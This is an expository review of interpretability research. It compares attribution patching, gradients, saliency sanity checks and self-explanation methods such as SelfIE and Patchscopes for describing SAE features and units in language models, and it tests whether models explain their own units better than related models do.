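Conductance and ablation measure different things when units are redundant. Suppose the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), with units a and b both at 1. Ablating either unit alone leaves the output at 1. If both rise together from 0, the output increases only during the first half of the path, and each unit gets a conductance of ½. These conductances add up to the total change in output, so they divide credit fairly, but they are poor predictors of the effect of removing one unit.

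### How close the estimates come to real interventions

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with real patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country for Barcelona, and the patched activations came from a prompt about Beijing. Attribution patching found the units with the largest effects in far fewer runs than any of the other methods they tried. Underestimating a unit's effect is a more serious error than overestimating it. Researchers can catch an overestimate by patching the top candidates for real, but they won't think to check a unit with a large effect if its estimate is small.

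Kramár and colleagues traced such misses to two causes. One is saturation, particularly in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. The other is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, which may be opposite. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect one is −9, the total is +1. An estimate of −9.9 for the indirect effect is only 10 per cent off, but it shrinks the estimated total to +0.1. They recalculate the attention weights exactly to deal with saturation, and repeat the backward pass with one layer's gradient removed at a time to deal with cancellation. They also patch random groups of the units they haven't checked to find out whether large effects remain hidden.

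*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a related failure. A token can gain attention only if other tokens lose some. If several tokens carry nearly the same information, the effects of these gains and losses cancel, and the gradient is close to zero even though the attention matters to the output.

The size of the errors depends heavily on the model and the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured them on the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Attention heads are larger than units, so these figures are only indirect evidence about units. In the first task below, the model must work out who receives something, as in "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to".

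| Model and task | Error of attribution patching | Error of integrated gradients (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, recipient | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-2, larger number | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Across all fourteen pairs of model and task, attribution patching had errors between 7 and 69 per cent. Ten steps of integrated gradients nearly removed the error in some cases and barely reduced it in others, although enough steps should in principle remove it. For models of 8 billion parameters or more, the ten steps would also have taken about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

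Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from the layers after the component. The curvature of the network's response was 2 to 66 times the value calculated from the component's own activation function, and the two were almost unrelated. They therefore add the next term of the series, ½ (a′ − a)² · ∂²y/∂a², calculated through the whole remaining network. For neurons, this reduced the error by 56 to 67 per cent when they measured the activation before the neuron's own activation function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent when they measured it afterwards, probably because the activation function is the most curved step. In one case, the extra term raised the error for attention heads from 22 to 47 per cent, because the change was too large for the series to work in a single step.

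Results for neurons are more encouraging. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied layers of up to 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. On a single prompt, the gradient estimates for many neurons were wrong in the same direction, so they patched a small sample of neurons and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. They spent the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, the total error was about 1 per cent of the total effect. Measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates, without any shift, could also reach 1 per cent, but the number of measurements needed per layer ranged from 32 for subject-verb agreement to 5,664 for factual recall. This again suggests that the gradient estimates were good on some tasks and mediocre on others.

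Gradient estimates can become useless when applied to whole layers instead of single units. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and real effects layer by layer in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π₀.₅, indistinguishable from zero. *RelP* (2025) replaces the ordinary gradient rules with different rules for passing relevance backwards, and reports estimates closer to the effects measured by real patching, particularly for the residual stream.

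### Gradients and associations

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, directly compared gradients with the trigger-based evidence behind most labels. On tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic, they ablated SAE features from four language models one at a time and checked whether two predictions of the effect had the right sign. One prediction came from the gradient, and the other from a straight line fitted to the feature's activation and the model's output over many prompts.

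Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the fitted line in 17 to 35 per cent. The fitted line did worse than chance partly because it used only the feature's activation at the last token. It therefore predicted no effect for features active earlier in the prompt, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong.

But associations also fall short for a general reason. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the output copies the second. In any set of texts, the output rises by 1 whenever the first unit does, so the first unit appears to have an effect of 1. But raising the first unit alone doesn't change the output, and its gradient is correctly 0. Guo and colleagues prove that observation alone can't determine the effect of an intervention that moves the network's activations in a direction they never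 take on natural prompts. The gradient can determine this effect, at least for small changes, because it comes from the network's weights.

In their steering experiments, the gradient predicted the result almost perfectly for steps of a quarter of a standard deviation. When the researchers raised a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, the gradient still gave the right sign for the effect nearly every time. At five times that amount, the real effect per unit of steering differed from the gradient by more than half in most cases. Researchers who steer a feature strongly to see what it does are therefore often outside the range where its gradient is informative.

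Gradients can also mislead in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the features with the highest scores on each input and set the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) explains that a small change earlier in the network can push a feature past the cutoff, making its activation jump. A gradient calculated just before the jump does not predict it.

### Does the result depend on the network at all?

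An image made from gradients can look convincing for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer, have caused the most concern. They explain whole predictions rather than individual units, but the checks researchers designed for them apply to any gradient-based explanation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compare a network's saliency maps before and after replacing its trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively until the whole network is random. If a map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. They illustrate the idea with the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. They also train a network on shuffled labels, which should also change the maps. According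 to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the training data. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, so its result is no longer a gradient.

A later replication, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), supports this explanation. All the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

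*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one prominent object on a plain background, a trained and a random network might both produce a map of its outline. The paper therefore uses images with several objects and trains one network to identify, say, the digit and another to identify the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, marking the object the network learned to use, so the original test may have been too harsh on guided backpropagation. The paper also notes that nobody knows what the correct map would look like, so passing the test doesn't establish that a map is right.

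A unit's plain gradient passes the test almost automatically, because its formula contains the weights of the layers concerned. The test mainly catches methods that alter the gradient to produce a better picture. In the saturation example, the gradient of 0 depends entirely on the network's arithmetic but still poorly predicts the effect of ablation.

### From a number to a meaning

A gradient comes from the network's own arithmetic, so it can't be a post hoc account. It describes how the network responds to very small changes around one input, so it can mislead researchers who apply it to large changes or to other inputs.

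Even an accurate gradient gives only the size and direction of a unit's effect. Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. When Guo and colleagues ablated a feature that ranked only 23rd by its association with the model's answers, the probability rose to 0.403, close to the value predicted from the gradient. (They chose this example after seeing their results.) The feature evidently lowers the probability of "Turkish" in this sentence, but it might represent other languages spoken in Turkey, a tendency to continue with a word like "several", or something with no short name. Its gradients on other tokens and prompts would narrow down the possibilities.

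## What does an untrained network say when one of its units is inserted into a prompt?

Instead of computing a unit's gradients, researchers can insert the unit into a prompt and have the network generate words to describe it. This requires no training and no collection of example texts. Researchers first used the method to read whole activation vectors and later applied it to single units.

### How the method works

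Language models can summarise or repeat a passage in their prompt. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) put an activation vector where the passage would normally be. They first run the network on an ordinary text and save the vector at one layer and one token position. They then give the same network a placeholder followed by a request to repeat or summarise the message, and overwrite the placeholder's vector at a chosen early layer with the saved one. The network writes its answer token by token, with the saved vector in place throughout. In most of their experiments, they used Llama 2 70B, repeated the placeholder five times and made the replacement at layer 3.

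A fluent model tends to keep writing after it has used up what the vector contained. If the answer is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have held only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore score each word of the answer:

relevance = P(word | earlier words, vector inserted) − P(word | earlier words, vector not inserted)

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the vector and 0.01 without it. Its relevance is the difference, 0.89, so its probability depends on the vector. If "tourist" has a probability of 0.30 with the vector and 0.28 without it, its relevance is only 0.02, because the words before it already make it likely.

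Chen and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of scenes from text-based games. They inserted the vector for an object and asked which of two states the object was in. The answers were right about 60 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the layer the vector came from. A linear classifier trained on 100 examples did about as well. The vectors were whole activations, so the result shows that a network can put some of its internal information into words, but not that it can describe a single unit.

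Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a general framework in *Patchscopes*. The researcher can choose the prompt, the position, the layer, a function that transforms the vector before insertion, and even a different model to receive it. In one example, they ran Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the vector at the last token and inserted it into a prompt that asked for a description. When the vector came from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. When it came from layer 5, the model described a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and when it came from layer 6, the model described Diana herself, including her dates and her humanitarian work.

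The vector from layer 6 may only have identified Diana, and the later layers could have added those dates from the network's general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the information can be decoded from the vector with the help of the computation after the insertion.

*Superscopes* (2025) describes a similar earlier method, Dar's Speaking Probes (2023), which inserts a neuron's "key", the weights through which the neuron reads the residual stream. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to SAE features. Their prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X" and starts the answer with `The meaning of the word "X" is "`. At layer 2, they replace the vector at each X with s·d, where d is the feature's direction and s is a scale factor. The network then completes the sentence.

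An SAE feature has a fixed direction, so this version needs no first run and no source text. The network can't take hints from a surrounding passage, but the wording of the question can still influence its answer.

### Choosing the scale

At low scales, Kharlapenko and colleagues often got explanations that contradicted one another, while at high scales they got generic ones, such as a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific". The best scale differs from feature to feature.

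In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) inserted one feature of a Llama model at three scales, an example they admit they picked for effect. To test each answer, they had the model write short conversations that matched it and counted how many activated the feature.

| Scale | Start of the answer | Conversations that activated the feature |
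|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| 2 | A device or system that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| 3 | A formal meeting or gathering | 3% |

Descriptions of the feature as code that handles events, such as a click in a program, scored 98 to 100 per cent. The answer at scale 2 was therefore roughly right, but all three answers are worded like dictionary entries, and a reader can't tell from the wording which one to believe.

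Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for signs of a good scale that a computer could check. The simplest explanation for the failures at low scales is that the signal is too weak to affect the answer. If the direction does influence the answer, there should be some trace of it at the last token of the prompt, where the network begins its answer. They therefore measured self-similarity, the cosine between the residual stream at that token in layer 16 and the feature's direction. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

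If a feature's self-similarity stays low at every scale, the method usually can't explain it. But self-similarity keeps rising after the answers have become generic, so its highest value doesn't mark the best scale. Kharlapenko and colleagues give about 0.01 as a rough threshold for success. This is smaller than the typical cosine between two random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional residual stream, which is about 0.02 in absolute value. The threshold is therefore a rule of thumb from experience, and the best value varies between layers.

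To detect generic answers, they used the entropy of the network's prediction for the first token of the answer:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Four tokens with a probability of 0.25 each give 2 bits, while one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01 give about 0.24 bits. The entropy tended to rise at high scales and often dipped between scales of 30 and 50, and this dip frequently coincided with the best explanation. Entropy alone can't be used to choose the scale, because it is usually lowest at a scale that is too low, and sometimes at zero, where the prompt contains nothing about the feature.

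They therefore put both measures on a common range and combined them:

score = α · (self-similarity) − (1 − α) · (entropy)

Suppose α is 0.5 and the self-similarity is 0.4 at a low scale, 0.7 at a medium one and 1.0 at a high one, with entropies of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The scores are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05, so the medium scale has the highest score. This score ranked the best scale in its top three much more often than either measure alone.

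Neither measure compares the answer with the unit's behaviour. They can show that the direction has had a detectable effect and that the network assigns a high probability to one way of starting its answer, but that answer can still be wrong. One feature, which Kharlapenko and colleagues associate with "Sara" and "trace", had high self-similarity, yet its explanations were wrong. Another had low self-similarity, although the answers captured part of its meaning.

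### Agreement with existing labels

In a larger test, Kharlapenko and colleagues took half of the features from an SAE on layer 6 of Gemma 2B. They generated explanations at 32 scales between 0 and 200 and filtered out cases where self-similarity never rose high enough. They then used Llama 70B to judge whether the explanations agreed with each feature's existing label on Neuronpedia. Llama judged that they agreed for about 51 per cent of features when given all 32 explanations, and for about 54 per cent when given only the three with the highest combined score. Those three were among the 32, so the small gain must come from removing distracting answers.

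The researchers then manually examined 100 of the disagreements from the first version of the test, once with a lenient standard that accepted a description of the general idea and once with a strict one that left less room for interpretation.

| Verdict on 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation was right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the label was right | 9 | 21 |
| Both were right | 30 | 29 |
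| Both were right, but the correct self-explanation was not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both were wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature was hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

The self-explanations did clearly better than the labels on the lenient standard and about as well on the strict one. Llama 70B had also been a poor judge, since people found both descriptions right in 35 or 39 of these 100 supposed disagreements. If the sample is typical and the judge was right about the agreements, both descriptions were acceptable for nearly 70 per cent of features. However, the researchers judged the sample themselves and did not take a similar sample of the agreements.

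The labels were also weak competition. GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few of each feature's top examples, and Kharlapenko and colleagues say that this makes the comparison not fully fair. Pepper and colleagues later compared the untrained method with existing labels on other SAEs, again by generating texts from each description and counting how many activated the feature:

| Features tested | Untrained self-explanation | Existing label |
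|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope SAEs | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire SAE | 36.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire SAE | 48.1% | 50.0% |

The untrained method did worse on the smaller model and about as well on the larger one. Pepper and colleagues also generated answers at six scales, tested each against the feature and kept the best, which is help an ordinary user would not have. In a second test on the 70B model, a judge used the description to recognise texts that activate the feature. The untrained method scored 0.538 out of 1, and the labels scored 0.673.

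### The sense of a word and its spelling

The gap between the lenient and strict results comes largely from features like one that Kharlapenko and colleagues call "compile". Its strongest activations are all on the word "compile", and it activates weakly on some synonyms. The label correctly named the word, while the self-explanations gave its broader meaning. That meaning might satisfy someone who wanted to know what the feature represents, but anyone using it to predict activations would overestimate how strongly the feature responds to synonyms.

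Another feature is active only on words that start with "Char". When Kharlapenko and colleagues asked for its meaning, some answers described a gift, probably from "charity", and others described something beautiful or charming. Each answer seems to define a single word that starts with "Char". The definitions have almost nothing in common, so a reader who saw only them would struggle to guess that the feature is about spelling.

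The question is partly at fault, because asking for a definition assumes that the unit has one. When Kharlapenko and colleagues instead asked the network to repeat "X" four times exactly as written, they recovered some spelling patterns, including "Char" to some extent. When this prompt fails, the network usually produces a blank or the word "repeat", which is much easier to recognise as a failure than a false definition.

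The placeholder can also affect the answer. A reader commenting on *Self-explaining SAE features* noticed that, at high scales, explanations drifted towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because the placeholder, X, is a letter. The reader shortened the prompt and replaced X with the token that Gemma uses for unreadable text. By the reader's estimate, about 80 per cent of the answers for the "Char" feature then included the exact token. This was an informal trial on a few features, but the effect has a plausible mechanism. If researchers replace the vector at layer 2, earlier layers have already processed the letter X, and later tokens can draw on that. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect the same kind of contamination in their results. Pepper and colleagues avoid it by replacing the vector before the first layer.

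### What kind of evidence the answer provides

An untrained network's answer is an effect of the inserted direction, much like the text a model writes when researchers steer it. How well the answer describes the unit's ordinary effect depends on how closely the network's processing of the inserted direction resembles its usual processing, and the two differ in several ways.

In the test on Gemma 2B, the features came from layer 6 but were inserted at layer 2, so the layers in between processed a direction that normally appears only after they have finished. Chen and colleagues suggest that inserting at a different layer can work because all layers add to the same residual stream and may share a way of representing information. Their tests partly support this. Accuracy was generally higher when they inserted the vectors before layer 20 and fell with later insertion, perhaps because too few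 layers remained to carry the information to the answer. But these tests again used whole activations, which are closer than a single direction to what the network normally processes.

In ordinary use, an SAE feature also shares the residual stream with many other features, and its effect can depend on them. For example, the feature from Gur-Arieh and colleagues discussed earlier promotes "war" in business settings. If researchers insert it alone, the network might well output "war", but that answer would omit the business setting, which a correct description must include.

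The strength of the insertion is also artificial, because researchers choose a scale that gives a clear answer, and that scale may be far from the feature's usual activation. In steering experiments, Guo and colleagues found that very strong interventions can have effects quite unlike those of small ones.

The answer is weaker evidence about what triggers the unit. An SAE uses one set of weights to compute whether a feature is active and another for the direction the feature adds. Kharlapenko and colleagues insert only the direction, so two features with the same direction but different triggers would get identical answers at every scale.

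Feature absorption is a real case in which a feature's direction does not match its triggers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a feature for words that start with S. It may be inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Inserting the S feature might produce a good account of words that start with S, but it could not reveal that "short" is an exception.

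The answers still match trigger labels fairly often, probably because many features promote the same topic that activates them, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. For the other features, a self-explanation could describe the effect correctly and still score lower, because Kharlapenko and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues all graded explanations on triggers.

### Asking about a blank image

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* applies a similar method to models in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors and a language model describes the image. The researchers give the encoder a plain white image, add an SAE feature's direction to the vectors at every position in one layer, and ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image. Here the direction enters at its own layer, so the rest of the encoder processes it in the usual order, although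 the blank image is still an unusual setting.

They compared this with descriptions based on the five images that most activate each feature, and with a combined method that steers the encoder while it processes those five images. They used four measures:

- Overlap compares the part of an image that fits the description, as marked by a separate program, with the part where the feature is active.
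- The CLIP score uses a model that matches text with pictures to compare the description with the active parts of the feature's top images.
- Synthetic activation is the feature's average activation on images that a generator makes from the description.
- AUROC is the probability that one of these generated images activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so guessing gives 0.5.

The results below are for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder. The methods that use top images hid everything outside the active areas.

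| Source of the description | Overlap | CLIP score | Synthetic activation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Top images | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.723 |
| Steering with top images | 0.216 | 0.193 | 0.461 | 0.788 |

Steering alone scored close to top images on most measures but lower on AUROC, and that gap was larger in another model, InternVL3 (0.655 against 0.768). All four measures test what activates the feature, not whether the description is right about the feature's effect, so they favour descriptions based on activating images.

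The supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* reports a control that repeated the procedure for 1,000 features, using random directions of the same length. Synthetic activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008 and AUROC from 0.691 to 0.439, so the descriptions depended on the directions. The CLIP score fell only from 0.186 to 0.179, which suggests that it barely distinguishes a description of the right feature from one produced with a random direction.

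The researchers also asked for a description of the blank image without steering the encoder. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described white space. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, confabulated a bird in flight, even though it gave the best explanations when the researchers steered the encoder. A feature with too little influence on the model could therefore get a detailed description that has nothing to do with it.

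Steering avoided some errors that come from the top images. For one feature, the description from top images was a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. The researchers also looked at the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in overlap, which are therefore not typical. In InternVL3, when the researchers marked the active areas with a heatmap but left the rest of the picture visible, top images led to an animal description for 125 features that steering had described as background. The number fell to 19 when they hid the rest of the picture.

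The two methods were also useful for checking each other. Descriptions from top images scored higher on synthetic activation and AUROC when they resembled the descriptions from steering. Kharlapenko and colleagues similarly recommend reading a self-explanation alongside a label, because the two go wrong in different ways.

### What has replaced the untrained method

Newer methods add training before they ask the question. Besides the trained explainers of Li, Meng and their colleagues, Pepper and colleagues mention LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which fine-tune a language model to answer questions about inserted activations. Pepper and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter, which in its simplest form adjusts each vector h before insertion:

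z = αh + b

Here α is a single number and b is a vector, both the same for every unit. Answers produced with such an adapter score higher than those of the untrained method.

Pepper and colleagues also measured how well the network could predict the wording of existing labels after each adjustment. The error was 4.83 with no adjustment, 4.54 with the best α, 1.79 once they added b, and 1.62 with their best adapter, which was more complex. So b accounts for about 85 per cent of the total improvement, although it can't contain information about any particular unit. When they applied the adapter to a vector of zeros, the network produced generic descriptions in the style of the labels.

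The unit's direction still supplies the specific content. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, the answers were in capitals and were also accurate. But much of what the untrained network lacked was a cue about what kind of answer to give. An explainer can therefore get much better at predicting labels without learning anything about the individual units.

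## Does a network explain its own units better than another network does?

An explainer trained on labels can improve just by learning how labels are usually worded, so a good score doesn't show that it has special knowledge of the target model. Li and colleagues therefore use the same labels for one target to train several networks, including a copy of the target, and check whether the copy does best. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations should do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

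If the hypothesis is right, a bigger model couldn't explain the network's units as well as the network itself does. This would also suggest that the network's explanations draw on something inside it that another model can't easily learn from labels.

### Five explainers for one target

The target in the main experiment is Llama-3.1-8B. The units are SAE features from its residual stream, and the example answers are the features' labels on Neuronpedia. Li and colleagues held out 50 features from each of 31 layers, 1,550 in all, to test the explainers.

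Each training example is a question such as "What does X mean at layer 12?", with the feature's direction in place of the embedding of X. The direction enters before the first layer, as a word would. Training then adjusts the explainer's weights to reduce

loss = −log P(label | direction, layer)

Suppose the label is "city names", and the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8. The label's probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the loss is about 0.92. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 each, the loss falls to about 0.21.

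Li and colleagues trained four explainers besides the copy of the target. Llama-3-8B is the target's predecessor, with the same architecture and very similar training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the target after further training to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-70B belongs to the same family but is almost nine times as large. Qwen3-8B is about the target's size but comes from a different family.

The 70B model works with vectors twice as long as the target's, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors to the 70B model's length. In one version, Li and colleagues started the projection from random numbers and trained it along with the rest of the explainer. In another, they first trained it on ordinary text, so that a converted activation from the target came as close as possible to the 70B model's own activation on the same token. Qwen's projection also started from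 random numbers.

They compared the explainers with two simpler methods. One finds the training feature whose direction is most similar to the new feature's direction and copies its label. The other is untrained SelfIE, which inserts the new feature's direction into the target and keeps the best of five answers.

GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each answer matched the feature's existing label, from 0 to 1. People agreed with its ratings in about 81 per cent of a sample of 200. Li and colleagues also calculated simulation scores, which measure how well a description predicts real activations. The table gives all scores out of 100.

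| Explainer | Match with labels | Simulation score, SAE features | Simulation score, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
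| Untrained SelfIE | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Existing labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The copy of the target matched the labels much better than untrained SelfIE did. It also scored almost 18 points higher than copying the nearest label, so it had learned more than a list of labels for similar directions. Its simulation score was slightly higher than that of the existing labels, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the labels. They also read 100 answers that the judge had scored zero, and blamed the explainer for only about 27 per cent of them. They attributed most of the others to poor labels, inconsistent judging or features that are active too rarely to characterise.

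The last column concerns whole activation vectors. Li and colleagues treated each vector as a direction and tested whether its description predicted how closely other activations aligned with it. These scores show how well the explainers handle vectors unlike those in their training, not how well they describe single units. The copy of the target scored well, but Qwen and the 70B model scored worse than the target did without any training.

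The copy also needed far fewer examples than Qwen. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8 per cent of the training data, the copy scored roughly 54 points for matching the labels, which was 71 per cent of its final score. Qwen scored roughly 25, which was 35 per cent of its own final score and still well below the untrained target's. The copy's score was about 93 per cent of what copying the nearest label achieved with all the data. Li and colleagues speculate that the target needs so few examples because it can reuse circuits it already has for putting these activations into words.

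### The same network or a similar one?

Llama-3-8B, a different network from the target, did as well as the target's copy on every measure. This suggests another explanation for the results, that an explainer does well when it represents things the same way as the target, whether or not it is the same network.

Suppose two networks have learned exactly the same things and use two numbers to represent them. Network A represents cities by the direction (1, 0) and snow by (0, 1), and network B does the reverse. If a researcher inserts A's direction for cities into B, B will describe snow, even though it has learned as much about cities as A has. B would answer correctly if a projection first swapped the two numbers. Any third network that used A's directions would answer correctly without the projection.

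Several of Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They measured how closely each explainer's activations aligned with the target's on the same text. Average alignment was 97 per cent for Llama-3-8B, 85 per cent for the instruction-tuned model, 21 per cent for the 70B model after its pre-trained projection, and 0.1 per cent for Qwen. The simulation scores on full activations follow the same order: 49.3, 46.9, 33.8 and 21.1.

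This is only a correlation, and the models also differ in other ways. The two versions of the 70B explainer provide better evidence because they started from the same network and differed only in the projection. The pre-trained projection raised the match with labels from 63.9 to 74.1 and the simulation score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of the 70B model's disadvantage must therefore have come from poor translation by the projection.

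In a footnote, Li and colleagues report, without numbers, that explainers in early experiments struggled to reproduce the labels of features from parts of the target other than the residual stream. Those features belong to the target too. Li and colleagues suspect that a vector has to come from the same type of location as the one where it enters the explainer, which again points to matching representations.

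Li and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target. The target's own copy scored 43.5 for matching the labels, the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Read literally, the hypothesis is false here, because the instruction-tuned model explained the target better than the target's own copy did. Li and colleagues argue that the two Gemma models are only slightly misaligned, and that instruction tuning added abilities that mattered more than the misalignment.

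Similarity doesn't account for everything either. Qwen's activations were almost completely unaligned with the target's, but it still scored 70.3 at matching the labels. With enough examples, a different network can evidently learn to interpret the kind of direction it is trained on. Starting with the right representations helps most when examples are few or the vectors are unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They suggest measuring privileged access by how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's, and they group models closely related to the target with the target itself. By that measure, privileged access is a matter of degree, and a whole family of models can share it. But if privileged access means an advantage that an equally capable outside model lacks, the results for Llama-3-8B are evidence against it.

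Researchers could separate the two explanations more cleanly by training a rotated copy of the target network to explain the original's features. Rotating a network's residual stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, does not change the network's behaviour. The copy would therefore have the same knowledge and abilities as the original but represent everything in different directions. If it learned as slowly as Qwen, the original's advantage would come only from matching directions.

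Current evidence gives no reason to trust a network's explanation of its own unit more than an explanation from a closely related network given the same vector. Both explanations may be good, and the related network may even be the better choice in practice.

### Predicting the result of an intervention

The feature labels describe only what activates a unit. Li and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to predict the results of patching, which would require some knowledge of effects.

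They started with pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by the same short list of permitted answers. They divided the target's layers into four blocks of eight or nine. For one token and one block, they averaged the second prompt's activations across the block's layers and put that average into each of those layers while the target processed the first prompt. This could change the target's answer from France to Italy or leave it the same.

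The explainer received the first prompt, the averaged activation, the block and the token. It had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be after the patch. Li and colleagues balanced the data so that the answer changed in about half the cases. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain themselves and each other. The table shows how often both parts of the prediction were right.

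| Target | Explained by itself | Explained by itself, without the activation | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% | 3.2% |

Each model was better at predicting its own results than the other model was, and neither could do the task without training. However, an averaged activation contains thousands of numbers and replaces the target's state across a quarter of its layers, so the results concern blocks of layers at one token, not single units. A model could predict that replacing everything at "Paris" in the early layers will change the answer without being able to predict what any one direction contributes. When Huang and colleagues patched single neurons in GPT-2 XL, the answer never changed as expected, so in a comparable test for units, the model would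 probably have to predict small changes in the output's probabilities.

The lead also doesn't depend mainly on reading the activation. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen to explain itself without showing it the activation, it was still right 59.9 per cent of the time, nearly 6 points better than Llama explaining Qwen with the activation. The pattern was the same with Llama as the target.

One likely reason is that the explainer must name the target's answer even when the patch changes nothing. A copy of the target can do this by answering the question itself, since its answer will usually match the target's. A different model has to learn where the target's answers differ from its own. This is a kind of self-knowledge, but of how the model answers questions, not of its internal parts.

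An explainer could also learn to predict some outcomes from the location of the patch, without looking at the activation. Despite the balancing, patches at some locations in Llama's training data nearly always changed the output. When the patched token was the listed option that matched the original answer, patching the second block of layers changed the output in 1,266 of 1,318 cases. Patching the same kind of token in the last block changed it in only 16 of 149.

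Showing the explainer the activation raised its accuracy by about 4 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama. This is evidence that the explainers can use the content of an activation to predict its effect, but the gain is small compared with the headline figures. On the simpler question of whether the answer would change, Llama was also only slightly better than Qwen at explaining Llama, scoring 77.5 out of 100 against Qwen's 75.1.

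### What the training rewards

In the main experiment, an explainer scores well if it reproduces a label that another model inferred from texts that activate the feature. If the feature's effect differs from what triggers it, a description of the effect would count as an error, and training would discourage it. The two often differed in the comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, so such cases are unlikely to be rare.

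The explainer might still have learned something about the feature's effects, because the inserted direction passes through later layers much like the layers it influences in the target. But neither the judge nor the simulation score would measure this. Testing for it would require steering the target with the feature and comparing the resulting text with the explainer's description.

Another result suggests that the descriptions depend little on the feature's place in the network. Li and colleagues left the layer number out of 100 questions, and about 77 per cent of the words and word pieces at the start of the answers stayed the same. When they gave a wrong layer number, 75 per cent stayed the same. This makes sense for descriptions of what triggers a feature, since features for the same topic can appear in many layers. A feature's effect depends on the layers after it, so a wrong number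 might matter more in descriptions of effects. However, the direction itself may reveal its layer, in which case the explainer could safely ignore the number.

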